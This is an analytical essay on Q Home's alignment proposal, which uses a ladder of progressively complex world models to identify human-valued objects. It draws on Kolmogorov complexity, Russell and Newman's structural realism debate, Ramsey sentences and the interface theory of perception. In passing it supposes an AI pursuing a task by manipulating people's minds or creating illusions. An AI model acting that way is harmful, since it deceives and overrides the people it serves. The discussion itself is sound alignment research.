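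The AI then uses the scale to search for a series of world models, starting with one made only of V₁ variables. Next it searches for a model made of V₂ variables that predicts better, then one made of V₃ variables that predicts better still, and so on. Later models can predict more because their variables face fewer restrictions. If some aspects of the universe don't fit even Vₙ, the AI treats them as noise. It still needs to predict the noise, which could add up to a catastrophe, but the inner workings of the noise don't matter for stating goals.

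In a comment, Q Home describes how this could protect a diamond. A simpler model treats the diamond as a basic object, and the next model represents the world as clouds of atoms. The AI finds the cloud that corresponds to the diamond, and can then tell which of the more complex model's plans would preserve it. Elsewhere, Q Home describes looking for the variable in the complex model most similar to the one in the simple model, and checking whether it is the cause. Q Home acknowledges that finding the right cloud, taken alone, just restates the ontology identification problem. The ladder is supposed to make that step manageable by keeping neighbouring models similar.

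Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes, Nate Thomas and Oam Patel also used a series of models in an earlier proposal for eliciting latent knowledge. They suggested training gradually more complex predictors, each with its own reporter, and encouraging the difference between consecutive reporters to be simple. The Alignment Research Center objected that there might be fundamentally different ways to predict the world, with no gradual path from one to another. Q Home thinks the principle could be used to prove that neighbouring models need not differ in this way, but gives no proof. The belief that there are no large gaps between successive models rests on Q Home's argument that human values grow from simpler to more complicated versions.

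It is also unclear how to combine several properties into one ordering. A train is harder to comprehend or control than a dog because it is faster and bigger, but easier because it runs on a track and has no brain. In the appendix to *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home accepts that putting variables on a single scale requires arbitrary choices and loses information, but expects the loss to be small because human comprehension and actions don't seem to vary in very many relevant ways.

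### Measuring complexity and matching objects

Q Home says a formal version would need a measure of complexity that applies to different classes of models, and a natural way to connect models so that the AI can identify the same object, such as a diamond, in both.

The need for matching is easy to overlook. *Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of a learned model of its environment. It assumes that the agent already has algorithms for matching a description, such as a person's name or photograph, to a structure in the model. When a commenter on *Half-baked idea* recommended the paper, Q Home pointed to the passage containing this assumption and asked whether this "completely ignore[s] the main problem".

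The alignment researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel suggested in a comment that Q Home was looking for the *Kolmogorov structure function*. This builds on Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. The structure function describes a string of data s in two parts. A program lists a finite set A that contains s, and a pointer then picks s out of that set. If the program can be at most α bits long, the function gives the length of the shortest possible pointer:

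h_s(α) = min { log₂|A| : s ∈ A, K(A) ≤ α }

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin 500 times and writes each result down twice, giving a string of 1,000 bits. A very short program can list all strings of 1,000 bits, but the pointer then needs 1,000 bits. A slightly longer program can list only the strings in which every result appears twice, and the pointer then needs just 500. After that, each bit added to the program shortens the pointer by only about one bit, because only random coin tosses are left to describe. The steep drop in the pointer's length shows where the program has captured the pattern.

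Applied to a video, the structure function gives the best description at each level of complexity. These descriptions are somewhat like a ladder, and Q Home agreed that something like the structure function might supply the complexity measure. Gietelink Oldenziel thought the framework could also help connect models, since two programs can each list a set that contains the same video.

Q Home was not convinced, and explained why using the example of a long video of dogs. The structure function yields programs that generate sets of videos. One such program might simulate atoms, and the most dog-like things inside it would be stable clouds of atoms. But the structure function doesn't pick out those clouds, because it concerns the set of videos a program generates, not the objects inside the program. A measure of similarity between videos doesn't pick them out either.

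Q Home seems right about this. Any measure based only on what a model generates can't distinguish the scrambled models of the strawberry and the lamp from the unscrambled ones.

Q Home's alternative is to restrict the inside of the program. Some simple program describes how dog-shaped pixels behave. Q Home argues that if physical objects that people value cause those pixels, a program with a very similar internal structure must describe the objects. Finding the dogs in that program would be trivial. Making this precise would require a class of models that resemble their sensory data in structure and in how they change over time. Q Home asked Google's AI model Gemini for examples, and the only interesting lead was agent-based models, in which many objects each follow simple rules. Gietelink Oldenziel called Q Home's question "very good" and linked to two papers, but did not have time to answer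 in detail.

Program length also measures a different kind of simplicity from the one Q Home has in mind. Another commenter raised the Mandelbrot set, which has endless fine detail but is defined by a very simple equation. Q Home answered that the ladder does not use Kolmogorov complexity. It can't rely on that alone, because in the ball game a very short program, such as a pseudorandom number generator, can make single balls jump around in a way no player could follow. The proposal needs separate measures of how large a model is and how simply its variables behave.

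### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language, because a concept that takes one word in one language can take a page in another. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, raised this as a "big problem" in a comment on Q Home's April post. The ladder assumes that people and the AI share a single scale of complexity. If they don't, the AI might do something simple in its own representation but complicated in the human one.

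Q Home replied that there are many somewhat different scales, but that people and the AI share all of them, so designers can pick any one. The designers would start with properties that people definitely find easy to understand, then gradually relax them. Q Home expects this process to capture the variables that matter for human values long before it reaches anything that would baffle the best physicists and mathematicians. The AI would need to share only a small part of the human ontology.

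This reply works well for sensory data. People know the format of the picture, so an image that moves 2 pixels out of 100 has the same score whatever language the AI uses internally. For latent variables, the score depends on how the model stores them. Suppose the model records a box's distance from the left wall as a logarithm, and that distances range from 0.1 to 10 metres. If the box slides 0.2 metres in one frame, from 0.1 to 0.3, the stored number changes by 0.24 of its range and fails the cutoff of 0.05. If it slides the same distance from 9.8 to 10 metres, the number changes by about 0.004 of its range and passes.

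Speed also depends on what it is measured against. A commenter on *Half-baked idea* pointed out that something "staying in a single spot" is still moving through space with the Earth. Q Home agreed that this needed analysis and suggested using relative speeds. A formal version would have to specify what speeds are relative to and which ways of storing a position are allowed.

Steiner also worried that how easy something is to optimise can change with technology. In one of Q Home's examples, an AI whose task is to make cars pink should use paint rather than manipulate water droplets in the air to create an illusion. Steiner pointed out that paint seems easy only because society already has an industry that makes it. An agent starting from nothing could probably learn to manipulate people's minds before it could recreate that industry. And if holograms became easy to make, the agent would switch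 to those.

Q Home answered by separating the resources a technology needs from how hard it is to comprehend. If a technology is easier to comprehend than manipulating people but needs more resources, people can let the AI use the extra resources. If it is just as hard to comprehend, the AI should either not build it or keep its complicated effects away from people. This deals with the paint example, but it relies mostly on ease of comprehension, the part of the scale that depends on the choice of language.

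When another commenter, TsviBT, asked how anyone could tell which concepts an AI was using, Q Home replied that most of the post assumes the AI forms its concepts in a special language that lets people measure their complexity. TsviBT answered that getting an AI to do this and still be useful is almost a restatement of the whole alignment problem. Q Home more or less agreed, but argued that the post also describes the core principle of such a language. Current AI systems are neural networks, which have no readable list of variables to score. A designer might try to build the regularities into the training process, but Q Home said they did not know how to apply the idea directly to neural networks.

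## Why should physical things behave like their images?

Looking for the duck-like thing behind a duck-shaped patch of pixels works only if the physical duck behaves like the patch. Q Home's argument for expecting this starts from the claim that people could not have come to care about a thing if they could neither follow nor influence its behavior.

Put together from the two posts and their comments, the argument has six steps:

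1. People can value only what they can consider and act on.
2. New values grow out of older and simpler ones, so the limits on what people could once understand and control still shape what they value.
3. What people can easily understand or control behaves simply under normal conditions, and a few fairly simple mathematical properties capture this simplicity.
4. So the physical things that people value behave simply under normal conditions.
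5. Some simple program describes how dog-shaped pixels behave.
6. So if physical objects that people value cause those pixels, a program with a very similar internal structure describes the objects. If no such program exists, neither do the objects.

Q Home presents the first step as a logical truth, because people can't form preferences about things they can't consider. The second and third steps are based on introspection. Q Home treats the existence of the pixel program as guaranteed, but concedes that the final step isn't obvious and depends on an analysis of human values. Q Home accepts that the overall principle is false for some possible value systems, and so is empirical "in that sense", but argues that it is a priori true for humans, however wrong their beliefs about the world are.

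Q Home compares this to Immanuel Kant's proposal that objects must conform to our cognition. For human concepts to refer to anything, reality must have certain properties, so people can learn about reality by examining their concepts. Q Home argues that if no part of reality were simple enough for people, all their values would be incoherent and they could not understand or control the world.

But logic alone shows only that if people can manage dogs, then dogs behave simply enough for people to manage. We know from experience that people do manage dogs. The third step is also a claim about human psychology and could be false even if the first is a logical truth.

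The last step gives a sensible answer to Wentworth's puzzle in *The Pointers Problem* about the person who wants ghosts to be happy. If nothing in the world has the structure the person's concept requires, there are no ghosts to make happy. However, the same rule would also exclude a real cause that is unlike its image.

### Can people value what they don't understand?

Wentworth also points out that people value the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect. This seems to contradict the first step, but Q Home requires only that people could act on a thing in principle. A stranger's happiness meets this requirement because you could cheer the stranger up if you met.

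TsviBT made a deeper objection in a comment to Q Home, arguing that human values are provisional and depend on pointers to things people never fully understand. A friend, for example, is another mind that can always surprise you, and TsviBT considers this part of the point of friendship. Fun is similar because it involves seeking out what you don't yet understand.

TsviBT developed the idea in *Provisionality* (2023). An idea is provisional if a mind ought to treat it as open to revision, and *essentially* provisional if this stays true however much the mind learns. A mind can point to something it doesn't yet understand, and the pointer then serves as a provisional representation of it. Mathematicians, for instance, kept revising the concept of a function but preserved much of its earlier character. TsviBT's *human wanting* similarly mentions aspirations that a person holds only as a pointer.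 *Provisionality* suggests that preferences may be an exception, because a mind may keep them fixed, though they may come under pressure to change.

Q Home replied that people who seem to care about something incomprehensible really care about its comprehensible properties. Someone who can't keep track of a pseudorandom number generator's current value can still want its algorithm left alone, whatever the algorithm is. You can also want a friend's mind left intact without knowing how it works.

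This reply defends the claim that people value only what they can consider, but it weakens the rest of the argument. The search through the world model is for *objects* that behave simply, whereas the reply requires only the wish to be simple and lets the friend's mind be arbitrarily complicated. To leave that mind alone, an AI must first find it in the world model, and looking for simple behaviour may not help. The AI must also distinguish damage from ordinary change, since a friend's mind changes a little with every conversation.

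TsviBT thought that Q Home was no longer talking about human values, only about something like "short timescale implementations of values". In TsviBT's view, an AI that might kill everyone would have to do a lot of truly novel thinking, so human values would need to keep referring to the same things when the ontology changes. Q Home hopes to meet this need with basic concepts that do not depend on any particular ontology. The plan is to prove that an AI using them could prevent people from being killed, brainwashed or disempowered, even without precise definitions of "human" or "brainwashing". Q Home has provided neither the concepts nor the proof, so this is only a description of what the answer would have to achieve.

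Another commenter asked about people who want to improve their own minds and whose preferences might become increasingly exacting as they do. Q Home accepted that the principle might fail for such people in the future, but replied that it only has to hold for current human values.

### Thousands of years of good food

David Manheim, an AI safety researcher, gave delicious food as an example of a goal that people pursued successfully but understood poorly. For millennia, they chose the foods they liked more, tried others, and gradually improved their cooking without understanding the chemistry of food or the workings of the brain.

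Q Home replied that comprehending a thing means knowing how it behaves under normal circumstances, not why it exists or what mechanism is behind it. A caveman comprehends the cloud of atoms that makes up his spear because he knows what the spear does. Similarly, people can care about tastes without caring about the particular chemicals that produce them. They can also want the existing connection between chemicals and tastes to stay as it is without knowing any chemistry.

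This answers the example as Manheim first gave it. But Manheim then said that we learn nothing about the rest of a distribution from being able to sample it at the points we can reach. A cook can judge a dish by tasting it, but that judgement may not extend to a very different dish. For example, sweetness is a decent guide to nourishing food among fruits and honey, but lead acetate is both sweet and poisonous. Manheim expects simple extrapolation from familiar cases to fail more and more as an AI moves further from them, and considers this a central problem of alignment, perhaps *the* central one.

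Q Home answered that the proposal is for a task-directed AI, which would carry out limited tasks, such as painting a car, without causing large unintended effects. It isn't meant to extrapolate human values or learn them in detail. If human comprehension limits human values, and the limits are simple, designers can "draw a box around human values" and tell the AI not to disturb what is inside. The AI doesn't need to know exactly which contents of the box count as values.

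The narrower aim is a reasonable alternative to full value learning, but it only reduces the need to extrapolate. An AI that makes soup from a known recipe doesn't need a theory of taste. It still has to notice when circumstances stop being normal, because beyond that point people no longer understand how things behave. A capable agent can also create abnormal circumstances itself, for example by holding a photograph of a strawberry up to its webcam.

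Manheim also rejected the premise that comprehension limits values. He thought Q Home was confusing what people should be able to do with what they can do. Ideally, people could reason about everything they pursue, but in his view they mostly evaluate options directly, using brain machinery they don't comprehend, and make up good-sounding reasons afterwards. He added that philosophers have not agreed on a simple account of human values despite trying for millennia.

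Q Home considered this partly a dispute about definitions. You could count an oracle that solved certain problems as part of your problem-solving ability, and you can likewise count the machinery that judges food or paintings as part of your ability to comprehend. But counting it this way makes the third step harder to believe. Continuity, low speed and a small number of parts may explain why a ball is easy to follow, but they don't explain why a soup is delicious. Q Home acknowledged the difficulty and answered that values depend on this machinery only in limited ways, since people remember experiences poorly, enjoy very different ones and cannot access each other's. That is plausible for a rule like "don't kill everyone", but less so for a request to invent a good meal.

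### Simple behaviour is not yet likeness

Even if everything people value behaves simply, it could behave quite differently from its image. Q Home connects the two by arguing that people couldn't "meaningfully" interact with a physical thing if it did not behave like the object in their sensory data. People do act by watching what changes when they push or pull, but this requires only a reliable link between the action, the thing and the image. For example, a submarine pilot can control depth by watching a needle on a dial. The submarine moves straight down while the needle turns in an arc, but the pilot can still read the depth because each needle position corresponds to one depth. A display whose digits jump from one number to the next would also work.

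Simple things resemble images in a weaker sense. The properties in Q Home's ladder of variables come from sensory data, so anything that ranks as simple on the ladder resembles simple sensory data in general. A drifting cloud, a rolling ball and a walking dog all qualify. But to find the dog behind a particular patch of pixels, the AI needs the dog's movements to match the patch's more closely than anything else's do. Q Home's claim that the most dog-like thing would be trivial to find relies on this closer match, but the limits of human comprehension support only the general resemblance.

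The argument also doesn't work in reverse, from simple behaviour to value. A commenter on *Half-baked idea* warned that the AI might find the basic regularities in atoms, quantum fields or the individual cells of a person's body. Q Home believes it is easy to find which of the things people can easily interact with corresponds to, say, real diamonds. This may be true of diamonds, but it needs a separate argument.

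### From chairs to pain

The argument works best for an object like a chair, which Q Home considers easier to comprehend and control than a fly, which is smaller and faster, or the Empire State Building, which is too big and heavy. When someone pushes the chair, its image moves too. When the light goes out, the image vanishes but the chair stays, so the chair is even more permanent than its image. An AI that looked for the atoms whose movement best matched the image's would find the chair, or at least its visible front surface, which moves the same way.

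**A virus** is a harder case. Q Home notes that the full effects of flu on the body are hard to understand, but that it is much easier to understand how flu spreads and to diagnose it. That may be enough for an AI whose task is to stop people from catching flu. But suppose a laboratory wants an AI to destroy its vials of live virus and keep those of heat-killed virus. Both kinds look the same and move the same way when someone carries them. A technician can tell them apart by adding a sample to living cells and checking whether the cells die. Dying cells are good evidence of live virus, but they don't behave like a virus particle.

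**Radiation dose** behaves simply and is unlike its image. It is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of the body. A dose of about 4 joules per kilogram kills roughly half of the people who receive it and go untreated, but it warms the body by only about a thousandth of a degree, so people usually feel nothing at the time. They can reduce the dose by spending less time near the source, standing further away or using a shield. Over an hour beside a steady source, the total dose rises by 1/36,000 of its final value in each tenth of a second, which is far below the ball game's cutoff of 0.05, so it passes. A camera near the source may show white specks that each last a single frame. A pixel's brightness can then jump across its whole range at once, which scores 1.

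People also had no concept of radiation dose before the end of the nineteenth century. Q Home allows for new values of this kind if they are connected to something simpler. Dose is connected to illness because radiation causes illness, but a cause doesn't have to behave like its effect.

**Money** is easy to understand but doesn't change smoothly. If a bank balance ranges from 0 to 3,000 dollars and a rent payment takes 1,200 at once, the balance scores 0.4 and fails the cutoff. A regularity that fits money better is that what one account loses in a payment, another gains. The number of lives in a video game also jumps, and the player in Q Home's example finds it by checking when it rises and falls. So the proposal could accommodate money with a longer list of regularities. Looking for a cloud of atoms that behaves like the balance would be less useful, because the bank can move its records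 to new computers without changing anyone's balance.

**Another person's pain** is fairly easy to control, since a pinch starts it and letting go usually ends it. Q Home ranks hunger as easier to comprehend and control than anger for a similar reason, which is that simple actions can switch it on and off. But a camera records only the person's face and movements. The face is the physical thing that behaves most like the image of a grimace, so a search for likeness would lead the AI to facial muscles. An expression can also occur without the matching feeling, as in Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*, where a smiling face may really be a rictus grin. Conversely, a patient who is awake during surgery but paralysed by a muscle relaxant can feel pain without grimacing. An AI could distinguish pain from grimacing by intervening, because a painkiller relieves the pain and relaxes the face, while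 a muscle relaxant affects only the face. But to interpret the results, it would need a variable for pain in its world model, and searching for likeness to the image would not have led it to one.

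## Does shared structure fix what a concept refers to?

Searching a world model for the thing that behaves like an image helps only if few things in the model fit that description. In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell used a similar idea to explain how people can know about the causes of their perceptions. A year later the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that almost anything would fit the idea as Russell had stated it.

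The problem comes from the definition of structure. *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* (Frigg and Votsis, 2011) defines a structure as a set of objects together with a list of relations among them. Each relation is just the set of pairs, triples and so on that it holds between. Two structures are *isomorphic*, or have the same structure, if their objects can be matched one to one so that objects stand in a relation exactly when their partners stand in the corresponding relation. Three people ordered by "taller than" have the same structure as three books ordered by "more expensive than", even though people and books are otherwise very different.

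A *homomorphism* is a looser kind of match that preserves the relations but can send several objects to the same partner, so it may lose detail. Sorting a crowd into "short" and "tall" is a homomorphism if nobody in the short group is taller than anybody in the tall group.

### Russell's argument from percepts to causes

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that people directly know only their own percepts, such as the colours they see and the notes they hear. He thought they could infer the structure of whatever causes these percepts. If someone hears two different notes, two different stimuli must have reached the ear. Notes form a series from low to high, so the stimuli must also form a series in some respect corresponding to pitch. The inference doesn't reveal what the stimuli are like in themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared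 this to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

Russell treated physical objects similarly. People standing around a table have different views of it, which fit together by the laws of perspective as if arranged around a centre. Russell assumed that other, unperceived events complete the arrangement. Newman illustrated the reasoning with a white screen on which a chemical treatment brings out bits of a red pattern. If the bits fit a set of concentric circles, we can reasonably infer that the rest of the circles are there too, even where nobody can treat the screen.

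This is close to Q Home's step from dog-shaped pixels to dogs. Russell went further in 1919, arguing that if things in themselves differ in ways that correspond to differences in appearances, the two worlds must have the same structure, down to the number of dimensions. Demopoulos and Friedman quote the passage in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*.

### Six ways to order three objects

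Suppose someone hears a low, a middle and a high note, and knows only that the causes of the notes have the same structure as the notes. Any three objects can be matched with the notes, for example a teapot with the low note, a spoon with the middle one and the Moon with the high one. We can then define a relation R that holds from the teapot to the spoon, from the spoon to the Moon, from the teapot to the Moon, and between no other pairs. Under R, these objects have exactly the structure that the notes have under "lower than".

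There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to match the objects with the notes, and each gives a relation that works. The claim that some relation orders the causes like the notes is therefore true of any three objects. From it we can learn how many causes there are, but not what they are or which one goes with which note. More generally, Newman pointed out that a collection can have any structure, provided it contains the right number of things.

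Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, which Demopoulos and Friedman reprint. He wrote that his own claim to know only the structure of the physical world was "either false or trivial", and that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed.

Excluding R as a fake relation because it is only a list of pairs would not help much. Newman considered this objection and called such relations fictitious. But someone could put stickers numbered 1, 2 and 3 on the objects in any of the six orders, and "has a lower number than" would then be a real relation that orders the objects as the stickers do. Newman concluded that Russell would have to separate important relations from trivial ones, and that Russell could not do this if he knew only a relation's structure.

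### Defining things by their role

Q Home compares part of the proposal to the *Ramsey–Lewis method*, named after the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. It defines the unfamiliar terms of a theory by the role they play in it. Suppose a theory Π uses observational terms O₁ to Oₙ, which people already understand, and theoretical terms T₁ to Tₘ, which they don't. Replacing each theoretical term with a variable gives the theory's *Ramsey sentence*:

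∃t₁ … ∃tₘ Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; t₁, …, tₘ)

This means that some things, t₁ to tₘ, are related to each other and to the observable world as the theory describes. A theoretical term then refers to whatever plays its role.

Q Home gives the example of a patient who can't understand how the body works. A doctor can still tell the patient that something incomprehensible could kill them, or that changing it is necessary to keep them alive. The patient learns that the thing matters without knowing what it is. Conversely, if an uneducated patient complains that something is moving from one hand to the other, the doctor can look for a scientific explanation that fits. Q Home claims that an AI could automatically check whether anything in a complex ontology corresponds to a thing described in a simpler one, or else find that the search would take too much computation.

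The doctor's statements are informative because "kill" and "necessary" keep their usual meanings. Newman's objection applies when the relations become variables too. Frigg and Votsis give the example of the law that bodies with opposite electric charges attract each other. Its Ramsey sentence is:

∃X ∃Y ∃Z ∀x ∀y [(Xx & Yy) → Z(x, y)]

In words, there are properties X and Y and a relation Z such that anything with X stands in relation Z to anything with Y. This would be true even in a world without electricity, because Z could be the relation that holds between every pair of objects.

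Demopoulos and Friedman argue that the problem remains even for a full theory, which contains much more than one law. If the theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, it follows from set theory that its Ramsey sentence is also true, as long as the world contains the right number of objects. Two theories with the same observable consequences would then be equally true, even if their claims about hidden causes differed. Similarly, anyone who asks only for correct predictions has no grounds to reject the scrambled model of the strawberry and the lamp. The Ramsey sentence keeps the theory's observable consequences but adds very little about the hidden causes themselves. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists the belief that the Ramsey sentence states only a number of objects among common confusions about Newman.

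### Which relations count?

Most replies to Newman restrict which relations count. Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem in 1928, when he tried to define every scientific concept by structure alone. He saw that rearranging the basic elements always produced other relations with the same structure, so he allowed only "founded" relations, roughly, natural relations that people can experience. Carnap suggested treating foundedness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman call that absurd, and it seems odd for logic to determine which relations are natural.

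Later philosophers appealed to natural or causally significant relations without claiming that they belong to logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes a version by Melia and Saatsi (2006), who also proposed keeping the meaning of words such as "extended" that apply to both observable and unobservable things. Demopoulos replied in 2011 that even with these words kept, the Ramsey sentence has only the theory's observational content and a claim about how many things there are. He also objected that theories can make significant claims about relations that aren't natural. This could matter for a goal about money, since "owes rent to" is hardly a natural relation in the way "is near" is.

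Newman proposed giving up the claim that people know only structure. He thought they must directly understand at least one relation, which he called causal proximity and which holds between events that are next to each other, or overlap, in space and time. Russell replied in his letter that he had always assumed something like this. He believed that percepts and unperceived events could overlap, and that people can perceive the relation of overlapping. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Russell's book already contained the answer because it allowed that people perceive some relations. Demopoulos and Friedman object that Russell never explained how people could be acquainted with a relation that reaches beyond their percepts, and so seemed to assume it only because his theory required it.

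Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough?* defends Russell more directly, arguing that Newman never showed structural knowledge to be uninformative. Knowing how many causes there are is some information, but it would not help anyone identify which of them is a strawberry.

### What the constraint has to fix beforehand

Newman's objection would defeat a shared-structure constraint that only required a latent variable to resemble the image under some relation. Q Home's constraint is stronger, because people choose the basic regularities in advance, and these depend on particular relations, such as "near" and "later than".

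The AI must not be free to decide what these relations mean inside its model. Suppose a ball in Q Home's imaginary game made of tennis balls appears 2 metres from the left wall in one frame, 8.3 metres from it in the next, and 5 metres from it in the one after. The model could give these places the addresses 1, 2 and 3. The ball would then move one address per frame. The same trick makes any movement look slow and continuous, provided the ball never returns to an earlier place. If the model can choose new addresses for every variable, the constraint excludes almost nothing.

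Making all objects share one set of addresses largely blocks the trick. If the addresses were chosen to make the ball's motion look orderly, a box sliding from 2 metres to 2.2 metres might jump from address 1 to address 57. A designer could go further and make distances in the model match those in ordinary space. With either constraint, the claimed likeness between the model and the world becomes a substantive claim about how things move.

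Fixed relations also reduce the possible matches. If three images appear from left to right, and "left of" has its ordinary meaning for the objects too, only one of the six matches preserves the order. Some ambiguity remains when a structure is symmetrical. Newman describes four people who each know exactly two of the others, forming a ring. A map of the group, with a dot for each person and a line for each acquaintance, can be matched to the people in 24 ways, eight of which preserve who knows whom. Knowing which dot represents one person reduces the eight to two, and knowing which dot represents someone that person knows leaves only one.

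The proposal has a starting point of this kind, because people know the format of the image. To get from the image to the object, the AI also needs a fixed meaning for "causes". Q Home's search checks for causation as well as similarity, and restricting hypotheses to causal networks, as Arbital suggested, would be one way to define that check precisely.

### Perception as a desktop

Even with the relations fixed, the search fails if the world does not contain them. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) argue that human perception probably shares no structure with the world beyond what is needed to relate the probabilities of the two. They compare perception to a computer desktop. A blue, rectangular icon represents a file that is neither blue nor rectangular, but dragging the icon to the trash still deletes the file. On their view, space and time are the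 desktop, physical objects are the icons, and natural selection shaped them to guide useful behaviour, whether or not they resemble anything in the world.

They support this with evolutionary games. In one example, territories contain between 0 and 100 units of a resource, and a player sees each territory as red, yellow, green or blue. The payoff is highest near 50 units and falls off on both sides, as it might for water or salt, where too much is as bad as too little. A "realist" player sees the four quarters of the scale as the four colours in order, which is a homomorphism. The player can then distinguish yellow territories from green ones, which are on opposite sides of 50, but their payoffs are the same. An "interface" player sees the best amounts as blue and the worst as red, so red covers both very small and very large amounts. Players with higher payoffs leave more offspring. Across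 many versions of the game, interface strategies routinely drove realist ones to extinction, except when the payoff steadily rose or fell with the amount of the resource.

A second simulation, by Mark in 2013, let perception evolve from random beginnings. Robots collected cans from squares that held 0 to 10 cans each, and these amounts earned 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points in that order. The robots saw every square as either red or green, so there were 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to assign the colours. After 500 generations, the skilled robots all saw squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans in one colour and the rest in the other. If all amounts are equally common, these two groups are worth 0.5 and 6.6 points on average. Dividing the squares truthfully into 0–5 and 6–10 cans gives averages of 4.8 and 3.8, which is a much poorer guide to which squares to collect from.

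Hoffman and colleagues also answer an argument of Russell's about a marching regiment. The regiment's shape varies with the viewpoint, but the soldiers always appear in the same order, so Russell took the order to be real. Their Invention of Symmetry Theorem is meant to block this inference. Let P be the function from states of the world to percepts, and let G be a group of actions, such as turns or movements. The theorem assumes that acting on the world and then looking gives the same result as applying the action to the percept:

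P(g·w) = g·P(w)

The percepts can then have all the symmetries of G even if the world does not. In the proof, each state of the world is a pair (x, s), where x is the percept and s is everything the observer misses. An action must change x in the regular way but can change s in any way.

Suppose a climber on a spiral staircase perceives only compass direction, and twelve steps make a full turn. After twelve steps, the climber perceives the same direction as at the start, so the world seems to be a ring, but the climber is one floor higher.

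The theorem proves only that such a mismatch is possible. In the staircase example, the percepts are also partly accurate, because the compass direction does go round in a ring. More generally, suppose we group together all states that produce the same percept. Under the theorem's assumption, the actions rearrange these groups exactly as they rearrange the percepts, so some structure in the world always matches. Hoffman and colleagues can still question whether the groups are natural or a strange assortment of states that happen to be equally good for the organism. That brings the dispute back to Newman's problem of which relations count.

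A later paper, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, generalises the evolutionary claim. It proves that a strategy that maximises expected payoff consistently does better than one that first estimates the true state of the world, and that the advantage grows with the number of possible percepts.

### Perceptions that serve many goals

Cohen (2015) argues in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* that the interface theory starts from misunderstandings about perceptual representation. Anderson objected in the same year that an animal needs to know whether it has too much or too little of something. If it perceives only the payoff, it can tell that its salt level is bad but not whether to look for salt or avoid it.

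Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. They observed that the earlier simulations gave each organism a single task. But a frog might need moderately salty water for its eggs and fresh water to find food, and a percept that only distinguished good water for eggs from bad would not be enough for it to find food.

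Their simulations used eleven amounts of a resource, two colours and populations of 1,000 agents that evolved for 1,500 generations. Each agent could adapt its choices to the task it faced, but it had to see a given amount as the same colour in every task. The researchers called a strategy veridical, or true to the world, if all amounts below some cutoff appeared in one colour and all amounts above it in the other. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of tasks. With one task, a veridical strategy was the most common at the end of 8% of runs. This rose to 12% with five tasks, passed half with 200, and reached 97% with 2,000.

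The result depends on perception staying the same when goals change. If people saw an apple differently when they wanted to eat it than when they wanted to throw it, each way of seeing could be a separate interface. Berke and colleagues think perception does stay the same, citing visual illusions that persist after people learn the truth, but they acknowledge that psychologists dispute this.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a related result for a perceptual system that is fixed across tasks. If the system has enough percepts, the best one gives different percepts to any two states that the organism's tasks require it to distinguish. States that no task distinguishes can share a percept without hurting performance. With a single task, the best system can therefore be an interface of the kind Hoffman and colleagues describe. As tasks become more varied, the system has to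 preserve more distinctions.

Preserving distinctions is a weaker condition than the likeness Q Home requires. Dalla Riva's percepts are labels, so three states could receive three different percepts in any of the six possible orders and the organism would perform equally well. Preserving distinctions guarantees that a percept carries information about its cause, but not that the two change in similar ways.

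The evolutionary argument is weaker for an AI with a camera. Engineers design a lens to send light from neighbouring directions to neighbouring pixels, whether or not the result is useful. Hoffman and colleagues could reply that lenses and pixels are also part of the human interface, as they say of measurements with rulers and laser rangefinders. But strawberries would then be part of that interface too, so an AI that described the world in terms of objects in space could still find what people mean by a strawberry, even if space were not part of the world's ultimate structure. The interface theory would be a more serious problem for the proposal if the AI's best model had no level at which anything behaved like an object in space.

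## Which regularities can be imposed on a learned model, and how?

A shared-structure constraint needs regularities that hold for both objects and their images. Vision scientists have measured some of these in photographs of natural scenes, often by studying outlines. For example, they have measured how often two short pieces of edge that lie close together belong to the outline of the same object.

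### Outlines in photographs

For *Ecological statistics of Gestalt laws for the perceptual organization of contours* (2002), James Elder and Richard Goldberg asked people to trace the contours they perceived in natural images. A program matched each traced line to a chain of short edge fragments. Elder and Goldberg then compared neighbouring fragments on a line with fragments paired at random. Distance was by far the best clue to whether two fragments belonged together. According to a review by Wagemans (2012), knowing the distance removed roughly 75% of the uncertainty, while smooth continuation and similar brightness removed about 10% each.

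Elder and Goldberg also found that the probability of a gap of length d between neighbouring fragments is proportional to d^−2.92, so doubling the gap makes it about 7.6 times rarer. Sigman and colleagues had earlier found an exponent of only 0.6, so doubling the distance weakened the relation by about a third. But they had compared edges from all over the image, whether or not the edges lay on the same contour. The regularity seems much stronger within one contour than across the whole image. This is encouraging for Q Home, because it suggests that closeness is informative about objects as well as pixels.

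Geisler, Perry and Ing studied the physical scene more directly in *Natural Systems Analysis* (2008), extending a 2001 study by Geisler and other colleagues. They used photographs of forests, deserts, seashores and other places without human-made objects. Two people sorted the edge fragments by physical source, such as the boundary of a surface or the edge of a shadow. At any given distance between them, two fragments were most likely to share a source if they lay roughly on a common circle, as pieces of a smooth curve do. The odds against a shared source grew roughly with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance roughly quadrupled them.

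Both studies relied on people to supply the correct answers. Geisler and colleagues call their labels "approximate ground truth" and report that the labellers were confident about most fragments and largely agreed. But if people use closeness and smoothness to decide what belongs together, the results partly measure human perception rather than the scene.

A mathematical model avoids this problem because its inventor decides what is in the scene. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) uses a model in which objects pile up and cover each other like dead leaves on the ground. With this model, one can calculate the exact probability that two boundaries belong to the same object. The result matches the statistics of natural images only if the calculation accounts for which surfaces are nearer.

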